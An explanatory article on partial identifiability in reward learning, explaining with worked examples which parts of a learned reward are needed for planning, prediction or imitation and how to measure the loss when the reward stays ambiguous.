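# Identifying only the decision-relevant part of a learned reward

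## Why a learned reward is never fully pinned down

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers its objective from human behaviour or judgements instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The objective is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step an agent can take, and the agent tries to make the total large. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from demonstrations of the task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train large language models, usually infers it from comparisons, in which a person judges which of two pieces of behaviour is better.

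People turn to these methods because hand-written reward functions often go wrong. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what reward would suit a household robot or a car in busy traffic, and mention agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations or comparisons, and more data of the same kind does not separate them. Researchers call this partial identifiability, and they disagree about how much harm it does. A learner may need to know the whole reward, or it may need to know only enough to act well on the tasks people will give it.

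### States, policies and returns

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. At each moment the agent is in a state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves it to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy specifies either a single action for each state or the probability of each possible action. In the simplest version of the model, the reward depends only on the current state.

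Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards along one course of events. A policy's expected return is the average of these returns, weighted by how likely each course of events is under that policy.

Expected return can also come from a different sum, one that ignores the order of events. Count how much discounted time the policy spends in each state; this is the policy's occupancy of the state. As Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the value of a policy π is occupancy times reward, summed over states:

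J(π) = Σ d(s; π) · r(s)

Here d(s; π) is the occupancy of state s and r(s) is its reward. The occupancies depend on the policy and on how the environment works, but not on what anybody wants. Everything about what the person wants is in r. Now take two policies, A and B, and subtract:

J(A) − J(B) = Σ [d(s; A) − d(s; B)] · r(s)

If both policies spend the same discounted time in a state, that state's reward does not affect this sum. A learner can therefore misestimate that reward by any amount and still rank the two policies correctly.

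The true reward is the reward function that correctly represents what the person wants. The learner does not see it. Regret is the expected return of the best policy minus the expected return of the policy the agent follows, both computed under the true reward.

### Four foods and two plans

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the point with a robot that gathers food for a person. The robot can make four moves on a small grid that holds a cherry, an apple, a pear and some corn. It cannot pass through walls, and more food is always better. It knows the map but not the person's tastes. Only two plans could plausibly be best. Both collect the cherry and leave the pear, but they differ on the apple and the corn.

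Suppose the true ratings are cherry 8, apple 3, pear 6 and corn 5. Suppose also that the pear cannot be reached in four moves and that no discount applies over such a short trip. Plan A collects the cherry and the apple, while Plan B collects the cherry and the corn.

| Food | True rating | Plan A collects | Plan B collects | Contribution to A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
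| Apple | 3 | 1 | 0 | +3 |
| Pear | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corn | 5 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Return | | 11 | 13 | −2 |

Plan B earns 2 more reward than plan A, so a robot that followed plan A would incur a regret of 2. The ratings of the cherry and the pear don't affect that result. To choose between the plans, the robot needs only the sign of apple minus corn, not the two ratings themselves. That sign is the decision-relevant part of the reward for this task, meaning the part the robot must get right to choose the better plan. Lindner and colleagues measure the saving by the number of questions the robot asks. A robot that tried to learn every rating equally well would ask about four foods, while one that first looked at where its plans differ would ask about two.

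The accuracy of a learner's ratings is a poor guide to how well it chooses. Suppose a learner believes cherry is worth 1, apple 1, pear 900 and corn 2. Most of these ratings are badly off, yet it picks plan B and loses nothing. Another learner believes cherry is worth 8, apple 4.1, pear 6 and corn 3.9. Two of its ratings are exact and the other two are off by only 1.1, yet it picks plan A, the worse plan. Joar Skalse makes the general point in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that two reward functions can rank every pair of policies the same way even if their values are arbitrarily far apart, and can disagree about every pair even if their values are arbitrarily close.

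What the robot must know also depends on the map. Suppose the apple came on the third move and the corn on the fourth, with γ = 0.9. Discounted to the third move, the apple would be worth 3 and the corn 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the corn would still be the better choice. With γ below 0.6, the apple would be better, even though the person's tastes had not changed.

### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

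Now suppose the person rates nothing and walks plan B while the robot watches. If the person chose well, cherry plus corn is worth at least as much as cherry plus apple, so the robot learns that corn is worth at least as much as apple, but it learns nothing about the pear.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work with the feasible set, which is all the reward functions that fit the feedback. When an expert demonstrates a policy and the learner assumes it is optimal, the feasible set contains every reward function under which no policy earns a higher expected return than the expert's. After the walk, the set includes the true ratings, the list with the pear at 900, and the true ratings all multiplied by five. It also includes a rating of zero for everything because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every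 policy is optimal when nothing earns any reward.

This problem has been known since the field began. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called it degeneracy and proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy outperform its alternatives by as much as possible. That rule excludes the all-zero reward and gives the learner something definite to work with. But the rule, rather than the demonstrations, determines which of the fitting rewards is chosen.

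Amin and colleagues state that nobody can identify a person's reward from behaviour in a single task, because infinitely many reward functions yield exactly the observed policy. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, this uncertainty does not shrink as the sample grows, so watching the person walk the same route a thousand times would not help.

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about their reward than one who never does. Many methods assume that people err more often when two options are close in value. If so, the frequency of errors indicates the size of the gap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what even a complete record of such behaviour would leave undetermined, including potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns a number to each state, then adds the (discounted)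 number for the state the agent enters to the reward and subtracts the number for the state it leaves. Over a whole sequence of steps, these changes cancel except for an amount that depends only on where the agent started. The rewards at each step can therefore look quite different while the person's behaviour stays exactly the same.

Comparisons have the same trouble in a milder form. If the learner takes a comparison at face value, "B is better than A" gives one inequality between two returns, which here is again that corn beats apple. Most RLHF work uses a noisy version, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers B depends on the gap between the returns G(A) and G(B):

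P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(A) − G(B)))

With returns of 11 and 13, the person would choose plan B about 88 times in 100. From enough answers, the learner could infer the gap of 2, although it needs only the sign. It still couldn't infer the rewards for the cherry, which cancels out, or the pear, which never appears. Rewards of 1 for the apple and 3 for the corn would also produce the same 88 per cent. A perfectly consistent person would choose plan B every time, so the learner could infer only which plan has the higher return.

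How much comparisons can reveal about a reward depends on what people get to compare. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between complete courses of events, each beginning where the agent begins, cannot rule out a form of potential shaping or determine the reward of steps the agent can never reach. If people could compare any fragments, even a single step against no step, their answers would determine the reward of every step that is possible in the environment, which is very nearly the whole reward. But this would require unlimited answers from people whose errors follow the assumed formula exactly, at a known noise level. It would also leave undetermined the reward of steps that are impossible in this environment but may be possible in another.

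Each new piece of feedback shrinks the feasible set, because the true reward must fit all the pieces at once, and a mixture of sources can rule out more rewards than any one of them. A learner can also shrink the set by adding assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects this work to the economics of choice, cites a result by van der Laan and colleagues that the reward becomes exactly identifiable if a known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. This assumption supplies a zero point that the choices alone do not. Lazzati and Metelli are wary of relying on either remedy, since further feedback may not be available and the assumptions may be too strong.

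All of this assumes that the learner has the right model of the person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat errors in that model as a second problem, which they call misspecification. If the person walked to the corn because a wall hid the apple, the robot's inference about their tastes is unsound, and the feasible set may not contain the true reward. Partial identifiability would remain even with a perfect model of how people choose.

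Most algorithms pick some member of the feasible set and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli object that nothing justifies the pick and that the usual methods don't estimate how much harm it might do. For the food robot, the pick does no harm in almost every case. Any feasible reward that ranks corn strictly above apple makes the robot follow plan B, and only a tie, such as zero for everything, leaves it without guidance.

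### How much of the reward a learner needs

Cases like this one motivate the claim that a learner needs to know only the parts of a reward that matter for its intended uses, such as computing a policy or predicting what someone will do. Skalse and colleagues write that identifying a reward function uniquely is "often unnecessary", because all the plausible candidates may lead to the same outcome. They call the amount of ambiguity a use allows its ambiguity tolerance, and they order uses and data sources by it. Skalse and Abate note that a system that learns a reward in order to imitate someone need not recover that person's real intentions as long as the imitation improves, but a system meant to find out what the person wants must recover them.

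One objection is that for an agent with open-ended tasks, every part of the reward is decision-relevant. A learner could copy the person's policy instead of learning a reward, but Lindner and colleagues note that policies tend to transfer poorly between environments, and a reward function is supposed to transfer better. When the reward is reused in a new environment, though, the parts that were never learned can start to matter. Suppose a gap opens in the wall, so that the robot can reach either the pear or the corn after the cherry. The best plan is now cherry and pear, worth 14, but a robot that knows only that corn beats apple has no basis for choosing it. Lindner and colleagues concede that their method, designed for a single environment, may not be the best one for learning a reward that generalises.

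Skalse expects that people will at some point give an AI system a reward function to optimise in "some large and open-ended domain". Nobody could list in advance which parts of the reward would matter there. In such cases, where the use is not yet known, Lazzati and Metelli's framework makes the aim to get the reward itself right.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the same divide in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. A narrow system learns that someone wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone, while an ambitious one learns enough to keep pursuing that person's goals if they died tomorrow. Christiano doubts that anything less than ambitious learning solves the final problem, but argues that narrow learning can achieve more than it seems to, partly because a system can keep asking questions as circumstances change. Ambitious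 learning may also lack a fixed target. According to *What is narrow value learning?*, people have not yet developed criteria for judging situations that no one has encountered.

The two claims are compatible. Someone can accept that a learner needs only the decision-relevant part of the reward and also hold that, for a sufficiently general agent, this part is the entire reward. The disagreement is over how quickly the decision-relevant part grows as the number of tasks increases, and whether the learner must identify all of it before starting work.

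## Ordering the uses of a reward by the ambiguity they tolerate

The food robot could choose between its two plans without knowing what the pear was worth, because neither plan collected it. Skalse and colleagues provide a general test for cases like this. It determines whether unlimited feedback of a given kind would be enough to get the right result from a given use of the learned reward.

### Feedback and uses as functions of the reward

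The test relies on feedback and uses having the same mathematical form, since both can be calculated from the reward function. Someone who knew a person's true ratings could calculate how often that person would prefer plan B to plan A, and also which plan is best. The learner observes the preference rate, which makes it a data source, but has to work out the best plan, which makes that a use.

If the data source is a function f and the true reward is R*, the learner observes f(R*). With unlimited data, it settles on some reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). The invariance partition of f groups together all reward functions for which f has the same value. The group containing R* is the feasible set that remains with unlimited data.

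A use g also has an invariance partition, which groups rewards that have the same value under g. The learner needs g(R*), which it can compute from any reward R′ with g(R′) = g(R*). Rewards in the same group are therefore interchangeable for this use, and the partition describes the ambiguity that the use tolerates.

A perfectly consistent person's choices between the two food plans reveal only the sign of the gap, corn minus apple, so the partition has three groups: corn better, apple better, and a tie. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, every possible gap has its own group. Either kind of feedback is enough for choosing the best plan. But a consistent person's choices are not enough to predict how often a noisy person picks plan B, because gaps of 2 and 0.1 have the same sign but imply rates of 88 and 52 per cent.

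Skalse and colleagues call f no more ambiguous than g, written f ≤ g, if for every pair of reward functions R1 and R2:

f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2)

Every group in f's partition then lies inside a single group of g's, a relation called refinement. When f is a data source and g is a use, g tolerates the ambiguity of f exactly when this relation holds. The learner can then pick any member of the feasible set and still get the right output. If the relation fails, two rewards produce the same data but require different outputs, and because the learner cannot tell which reward is true, it will be wrong in at least one of the two cases. The test does not measure the size of the resulting loss, whereas Lazzati and Metelli's framework does.

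The same relation compares data sources. If f ≤ g, feedback from f reveals at least as much about the reward as feedback from g. Some pairs of sources are incomparable because each reveals something that the other does not. The partitions form a lattice, so any two have a coarsest common refinement, which is the partition of the two sources combined. Combining incomparable sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either leaves alone.

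If g can be calculated from the output of f without going back to the reward, then f ≤ g. Any two rewards that give the same f also give the same g, so g is at least as ambiguous as f. For example, many algorithms first estimate a Q-function, which gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a particular state and following some policy afterwards. If two rewards have the same Q-function, any policy an algorithm derives from it will be the same for both. A proof that the Q-function is too ambiguous for some use therefore also applies to everything calculated from it alone.

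### Changes to a reward that can go unnoticed

Skalse and colleagues describe the groups in a partition by listing the changes that turn one member of a group into another. In their model, each step has a reward, and a step consists of a state, an action and the next state.

Potential shaping is the oldest of these changes. If Φ(s) is the number it assigns to state s, the new reward for a step from s to s′ is

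R2(s, a, s′) = R1(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an agent walks from a gate to a yard and then to a house, where the walk ends. The first step earns 0 and the second earns 10, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If Φ is 5 at the yard and 0 elsewhere, the first step instead earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second earns 10 − 5 = 5. The return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.

If Φ were 2 at the gate, every route from the gate would lose 2, so the best route would stay the same. If there were two gates with different values of Φ, routes from one gate would lose more than routes from the other. The best route from each gate would still be the same, but a person's preference between a route from the north gate and one from the south gate could change. Some kinds of feedback are therefore unaffected by shaping only when Φ is equal at every starting state.

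Redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for an action's possible results without changing their average. Suppose a trip to the beach is equally likely to meet sun or rain, and the rewards are 6 for sun and 4 for rain. Changing them to 10 and 0 keeps the average at 5, so an agent that maximises expected return values the trip the same, though the change would matter to a risk-averse agent. Redistribution also permits any change to the reward of an impossible step, since a step with probability zero adds nothing to the average.

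Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If the robot's returns of 11 and 13 become 22 and 26, plan B is still better. But a person whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model would choose it 98 times in 100 instead of 88, so scaling changes noisy feedback.

A looser kind of change keeps only the order of the step rewards and leaves zero at zero, for example by changing rewards of 0, 4 and 10 to 0, 6 and 10. Skalse and colleagues call this a zero-preserving monotonic transformation, shortened here to "order-keeping".

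Optimality-preserving transformations keep the best actions best but may reorder the others. Suppose a task ends after one choice among three actions worth 10, 6 and 1. Changing these rewards to 3, −50 and 2 keeps the first action best but swaps the order of the other two. In a longer task, one can pick any number Ψ(s) as the new value of behaving optimally from state s onwards. The new rewards must then make the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state equal to Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal, and less than Ψ(s) for every other action. In the example, Ψ is 3. Shaping, redistribution and scaling are special cases, but not all order-keeping changes are.

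Finally, masking lets the rewards of a chosen set of steps take any values. The robot's pear could go from 6 to 900 because the robot could never get to it. Some unreachable steps are impossible, such as walking through a wall. Others are possible, such as walking across a sealed room, but an agent that always starts outside the room can never take them.

### What each source and use leaves open

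Two models of a noisy demonstrator appear throughout this work. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q is the optimal Q-function and a larger β means fewer mistakes. A maximum-entropy policy maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness. The feedback may also concern trajectories, which are complete courses of events, or fragments of trajectories. A lottery is a gamble over trajectories with known probabilities.

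The table gives the results that Skalse and colleagues prove for a fixed environment. "Yes" means that changes of that kind never affect the item in the row, and "no" means that at least some do.

| Source or use | Potential shaping | Redistribution | Scaling | Order-keeping | Optimality-preserving | Masking of unreachable steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-function | no | yes | no | no | no | impossible steps only |
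| Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy policies | yes | yes | no | no | no | impossible steps only |
| Set of optimal policies | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | impossible steps only |
| Behaviour that an optimal policy produces | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Returns of trajectories | if Φ is 0 at every start | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | if Φ is equal at every start | no | no | no | no | yes |
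| Noisy comparisons of fragments | no | no | no | no | no | impossible steps only |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | if Φ is equal at every start; otherwise open | open | yes | open | open | yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | no | no | yes | depends on the environment | no | impossible steps only |
| Preferences over lotteries | if Φ is equal at every start | no | yes | no | no | yes |

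A use of a reward tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if every reward change that the data cannot reveal is harmless to that use. For example, noisy comparisons of trajectories cannot reveal potential shaping that has the same potential at every start state, or changes to the reward on unreachable steps. Neither affects how an optimal policy behaves, so these comparisons are enough to produce optimal behaviour. They are not enough to recover the Q-function, because potential shaping changes it.

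The results for the Q-function and the noisy policies follow in two short steps. The Q-function satisfies an equation that one can rearrange to give the expected reward of each action:

E[R(s, a, S′)] = Q(s, a) − γ E[Q(S′, A′)]

Here S′ is the next state and A′ is the action that the policy takes there. Q and the expected rewards therefore determine each other, and only redistribution remains undetermined. The second step concerns shaping, which subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s. If two actions have values of 5 and 4 and Φ(s) is 2, the new values are 3 and 2. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the better action 73 per cent of the time in both cases, because the choice depends only on the gap between the values. Doubling the rewards would double the gap and raise the figure to 88 per cent, so these policies determine the scale of the reward.

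For optimal demonstrators, the result depends on how they break ties. Skalse and colleagues assume that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so an action it never takes must be worse. This rules out the all-zero reward unless the demonstrator takes every action. Skalse and Abate prove that under any other tie-breaking rule, the demonstrations do not determine even the set of optimal policies. Wrongly inferring that an unused action is inferior does little harm if the learner only has to act well, because it loses one of several equally good options but never treats a bad action as optimal.

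Watching behaviour also reveals less than knowing the whole policy. If an optimal demonstrator never enters a certain field, a learner could believe that the field contains a fruit worth 900. But to explain why the demonstrator stayed out, it would also have to believe that stepping into the field carries a penalty large enough to cancel the fruit's value. With a noisy demonstrator of the kinds in the table, the learner eventually observes every step except the unreachable ones.

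Returns and Q-functions, for example, are incomparable sources. Trajectory returns can differ between a sunny trip and a rainy one, which the Q-function averages together, while some shaping changes the Q-function but not the returns. With both, a learner could work out the reward of every reachable step. A shaping that kept all the expected rewards unchanged would need Φ(s) to equal γ times the expected Φ of the next state, whatever the agent did. Since γ is below 1, Φ would have to be zero in every reachable state. However, most of the usual sources have similar gaps when they all come from the same environment, and Skalse and colleagues see more promise in combining data from several environments.

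Some of the ambiguity depends on how the reward is written. If the reward depends only on the state and action, not the next state, there is no reward to redistribute among next states, and the Q-function determines the reward completely. Some shaping is usually still possible even with this restriction. For example, in a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9 and Φ = −10 everywhere, shaping adds exactly 1 to the reward of every step, and no comparison between complete trajectories can detect it.

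The table supports the claim that learners can leave much of the reward unidentified. In a fixed environment, nearly every data source in the table identifies the reward well enough to derive optimal behaviour, given unlimited data and a correct model of the person. But Skalse and colleagues show that many of these sources leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the dynamics change.

### Why error-free rankings can be insufficient

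Noiseless comparisons are the exception. Suppose an agent can take a safe action, which always leads to a middling outcome, or a gamble, which leads to the best or worst outcome with equal probability. If the worst, middling and best outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 10, the gamble is worth 5 on average and beats the safe action. If they are worth 0, 6 and 10, the gamble is still worth 5, but the safe action is better.

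A person who compares the outcomes without error prefers the best to the middle and the middle to the worst in both cases, so more comparisons of this kind don't help. They reveal the complete ranking of the outcomes, but the ranking doesn't determine which of the two actions is better, and the wrong choice loses 1 unit of reward in either case. In the table's terms, the change from 4 to 6 is order-keeping, so the comparisons can't detect it, even though it changes which action is optimal.

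In a deterministic environment, each plan leads from a given start to one known trajectory, so the agent only has to follow the trajectory that ranks highest. When an action can lead to several outcomes, the agent has to weigh them against each other, so it needs to know how much better one is than another.

Noisy comparisons show which end of the scale the middle outcome is closer to. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the middle outcome is worth 4, the person mistakenly prefers it to the best outcome about 2 times in 1,000, and the worst outcome to it about 18 times in 1,000. If it is worth 6, the two error rates swap. This works without knowing β, which sets how error-prone the person is overall, because a different β multiplies both gaps by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

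With fragments, if the person prefers taking a single step to doing nothing with probability P, the reward of that step is

R = (1/β) · ln(P / (1 − P))

With β = 1 and P = 0.73, the reward is about 1. Here β matters because an error in β rescales every reward the learner infers.

All this depends on the errors following the assumed pattern. Suppose instead that the person makes a careless mistake one time in twenty, however far apart the options are. The error rate then contains no information about distance, and noisy comparisons reveal no more than noiseless ones. A learner that applied the Bradley–Terry model anyway would see equal error rates on both sides of the middle outcome. If it had asked about each pair equally often, the best fit would place the middle outcome exactly halfway, at 5, whether its true worth was 4 or 6. In both cases, the learner would wrongly conclude that the gamble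 and the safe action are equally good. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons rely "very heavily" on the precise structure of the noise.

A learner can avoid relying on a person's mistakes by asking about gambles. It offers the person a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. Suppose the worst outcome has a return of 0 and the best a return of 10. A person who maximises expected return switches to the gamble when p passes 0.4 if the middle outcome has a return of 4, and when p passes 0.6 if it has a return of 6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that consistent answers to all such questions determine the returns of trajectories up to a positive factor and a constant. Skalse and colleagues translate this result into rewards. The answers leave undetermined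 the reward's scale, potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable steps, none of which affects optimal behaviour.

Noiseless comparisons of fragments can occasionally do the same, because fragments differ in length. One environment from the proofs has a single state with two actions, which earn 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice returns 1 + γ, the same as taking the second once. A person who reports this tie reveals the ratio of the two rewards, leaving only their scale unknown. The gamble above has no such ties, because every task in it ends after one step.

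### When training does not reach the best policy

Computing an optimal policy tolerates a lot of ambiguity in the reward, perhaps too much. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning algorithms often have no guarantee of finding the best policy, so they suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ordering of all policies, not just which ones are optimal.

Suppose a learner assigns rewards of 3, −50 and 2 to the three actions worth 10, 6 and 1. This does no harm as long as training finds the best action. But if that action is hard to discover and training only ever tries the other two, the learned reward favours the action worth 1 over the one worth 6. The regret is then 9, whereas choosing the action worth 6 would have given a regret of 4.

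Skalse and colleagues left open which changes to a reward function preserve the ordering of policies, and Skalse and Abate answered the question a year later. They showed that, in an environment where the agent can reach every state, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling can turn one into the other.

The reason is geometric. Expected return is occupancy times reward, with occupancy now counting steps instead of states, so it is linear in occupancy. The occupancies of all policies form a convex set, since any mixture of two policies' occupancies is also the occupancy of some policy. Two linear functions that order every point of a convex set the same way can differ on that set only by a positive factor and a constant. Scaling accounts for the factor, shaping for the constant, and redistribution for changes that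 leave every expected return the same.

The ordering of policies contains more information than the ordering of actions, since policies can randomise. Rewards of 10, 6 and 1 rank three actions in the same order as rewards of 10, 3 and 1. But a policy that tosses a coin between the first and third actions earns 5.5 on average, which is worse than the second action when that action earns 6 and better when it earns 3. Preserving the ordering of all policies therefore also means preserving the relative distances between the actions' rewards.

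Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy demonstrations meet this stricter requirement because they leave only shaping and redistribution undetermined. Optimal demonstrations almost never meet it. Skalse and Abate show that they are guaranteed to reveal the ordering only in an environment with one state and two actions, where a policy is better the more often it takes the better action. In larger environments, they occasionally reveal it. For example, if an expert facing three actions uses two of them, those two must be tied and the third must be worse, which determines the whole ordering. Usually, though, very different orderings have the same optimal policies.

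A stricter use also requires a more accurate model of the person. Suppose a learner assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate prove that it will still infer the right optimal policies if the demonstrator in fact follows any rule that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance. To get the whole ordering of policies right, the learner can be wrong only about β, because a wrong β only rescales the reward and leaves the ordering unchanged. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal demonstrations has no such tolerance for error in either use.

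### People who discount the future unevenly

So far we have assumed that the person discounts the future exponentially, by the same factor γ for each step of delay. Behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, where a reward t steps away has the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to discounting of any shape.

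Their example is a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and enjoying the results one step later gives 30. Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the task. With k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so at the outset the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away. The rest of the plan is then worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

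Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. With any other kind, there is more than one way to define the best policy. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and goes home without buying. Behaviour therefore depends on how people handle their changing preferences, as well as on the reward and the discounting. Skalse and Abate leave open which of these models fits people best.

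For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated person, behaviour determines the reward up to an adjusted form of potential shaping. As before, the change lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, with values calculated as that kind of person would calculate them. No simple formula gives the new rewards, which must be calculated backwards from the end of the task and depend on the environment. Skalse and Abate do not have an exact result for the resolute person, whose choice in a state can depend on when they arrive there.

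This ambiguity becomes harmful when the learner plans with a different discount function from the person's. Suppose someone can take a reward of 4 now or set out for a reward of 10 that arrives one step later. With k = 1, setting out is worth 5 to them. The learner might instead infer that setting out earns 10 and arriving earns −10, which predicts the same behavior because 10 − 5 is also 5. If the learner then plans with γ = 0.9, setting out is worth 9 under the true reward but only 10 − 9 = 1 under the inferred one, so the learner takes the 4 and loses 9 − 4 = 5.

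Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment where tasks must end, whenever the person and the learner discount the first step of delay differently. In those environments, each reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the person but has different optimal policies for the learner. If the two discount functions differ only at longer delays, the problem still arises in at least one environment. A system meant to protect people from their own reversals would have to discount exponentially, and a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour does not contain enough information to determine what such a system should do.

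## Measuring the loss when the ambiguity is not harmless

The refinement test gives only a yes or a no. A use fails if even one reward in the feasible set implies a different output, however small the loss from the wrong output would be. Lazzati and Metelli show how coarse this test is with a single choice among three actions, where two rewards fit the feedback and Δ is a small number.

| Action | Value under reward 1 | Value under reward 2 |
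|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 − Δ |
| Second | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 |

Reward 1 makes the first action best and reward 2 makes the second action best, so the feedback fails the test for any Δ above zero. But if Δ is 0.01, a learner that takes the first action loses at most 0.01, whichever reward is true, while one that takes the second could lose 1. The test doesn't measure how large the possible loss is or which action is safer. Lazzati and Metelli add that, except for simple feedback and uses, even checking whether all the feasible rewards are equivalent is hard.

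### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

Lazzati and Metelli also describe a reward-learning problem by its feedback and its use, but they attach a loss to the use. The learner has to choose an output x, which may be a policy, a number or a reward function. L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. From the feasible set, the learner can work out the worst loss that each x might bring. The robust choice is the x for which that worst loss is smallest:

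x_robust = argmin over x of [ max over feasible r of L(r, x) ]

The worst loss that remains is what they call the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use:

I = min over x of [ max over feasible r of L(r, x) ]

If I is below the loss people will accept, the learner can go ahead. If it is above, no output has a good enough guarantee, and people must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

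The table lists the main uses in the framework, with every return computed under r. J is a policy's expected return, G is the return of a trajectory, and "abs" means absolute value.

| Use | What the learner chooses | Loss L(r, x) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a policy π | a policy x | abs(J(π) − J(x)) |
| Planning, possibly in a new environment | a policy x | J(best policy) − J(x) |
| Planning under a limit on costs | a policy x within the limit | J(best policy within the limit) − J(x) |
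| Saying how much better trajectory 1 is than trajectory 2 | a number x | abs(x − (G(1) − G(2))) |
| Saying how much better policy π1 is than policy π2 | a number x | abs(x − (J(π1) − J(π2))) |
| Learning the reward itself | a reward function x | Euclidean distance between x and r |

For planning, the loss is regret. In the example with three actions, the robust choice is to randomise between the first two. The worst loss is smallest, at Δ/(1 + Δ), when the learner takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ). With Δ = 0.25, the learner takes the first action 80 per cent of the time and loses 0.2 under either reward, compared with a worst loss of 0.25 if it always took that action. Lazzati and Metelli suggest mixing the two actions equally, but that would lose 0.5 if reward 1 were true.

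The food robot example shows how much uninformativeness depends on what the learned reward is used for. Suppose every food has a rating between 0 and 10, and the robot learns from watching the person walk plan B that corn is rated at least as high as apple.

| Use | Smallest worst loss before the walk | Smallest worst loss after the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between plans A and B | 5 | 0 |
| Saying how much better plan B is | 10 | 5 |
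| Learning all four ratings | 10 | 10 |

Before the walk, the robot can do no better than toss a coin between the plans, which loses 5 on average if one of the two foods is worth 10 and the other nothing. After the walk, plan B never loses anything. The possible range for the gap between corn and apple has narrowed from between −10 and 10 to between 0 and 10, so the best guess for the gap moves from 0 to 5. The best guess for each food's rating stays at 5. A person who rates everything 0 and a person who rates everything 10 both still fit the feedback, and each is √(4 × 25) = 10 away from that guess.

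So the same walk provides all the information the first use needs but doesn't help with the last. The strict test might reject even the first use. A reward that rates apple and corn equally makes both plans optimal, so the feasible rewards disagree if the required output is the full set of best plans. Lazzati and Metelli restrict every reward to values between 0 and 1. Without some such upper limit on ratings, the 0 would be the only finite entry in the table.

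### A prediction that no feasible reward makes

The robust choice can be one that the learner knows to be wrong. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025, first version) describes a driver who is late and does 100 km/h where the limit is 50. The learner has to predict the driver's speed on a day when they are not late. Only two rewards fit the observed behavior. Under one, the driver always drives fast, so the prediction is 100. Under the other, they break the limit only when late, so the prediction is 50. If the loss is the error in km/h, choosing either reward risks an error of 50, while a prediction of 75 is never off by more than 25. No feasible reward predicts 75, so a method that must pick a member of the feasible set cannot give the safest answer.

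Whether 75 is a sensible prediction depends on the loss. If only exactly correct predictions counted, 75 would certainly fail, and the learner would do better to choose 50 or 100 by tossing a coin.

When the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as distances do, the robust choice can at best halve the worst error of an arbitrary feasible choice, because any guess lies at least half as far from one of the two most distant feasible rewards as they lie from each other. Regret is not symmetric, and under regret the robust choice's advantage can be unlimited. After the food robot has watched the walk, an algorithm that picks an arbitrary feasible reward might pick the one that is zero everywhere, break the tie in favour of plan A, and lose as much as 10, while the robust choice, plan B, loses nothing.

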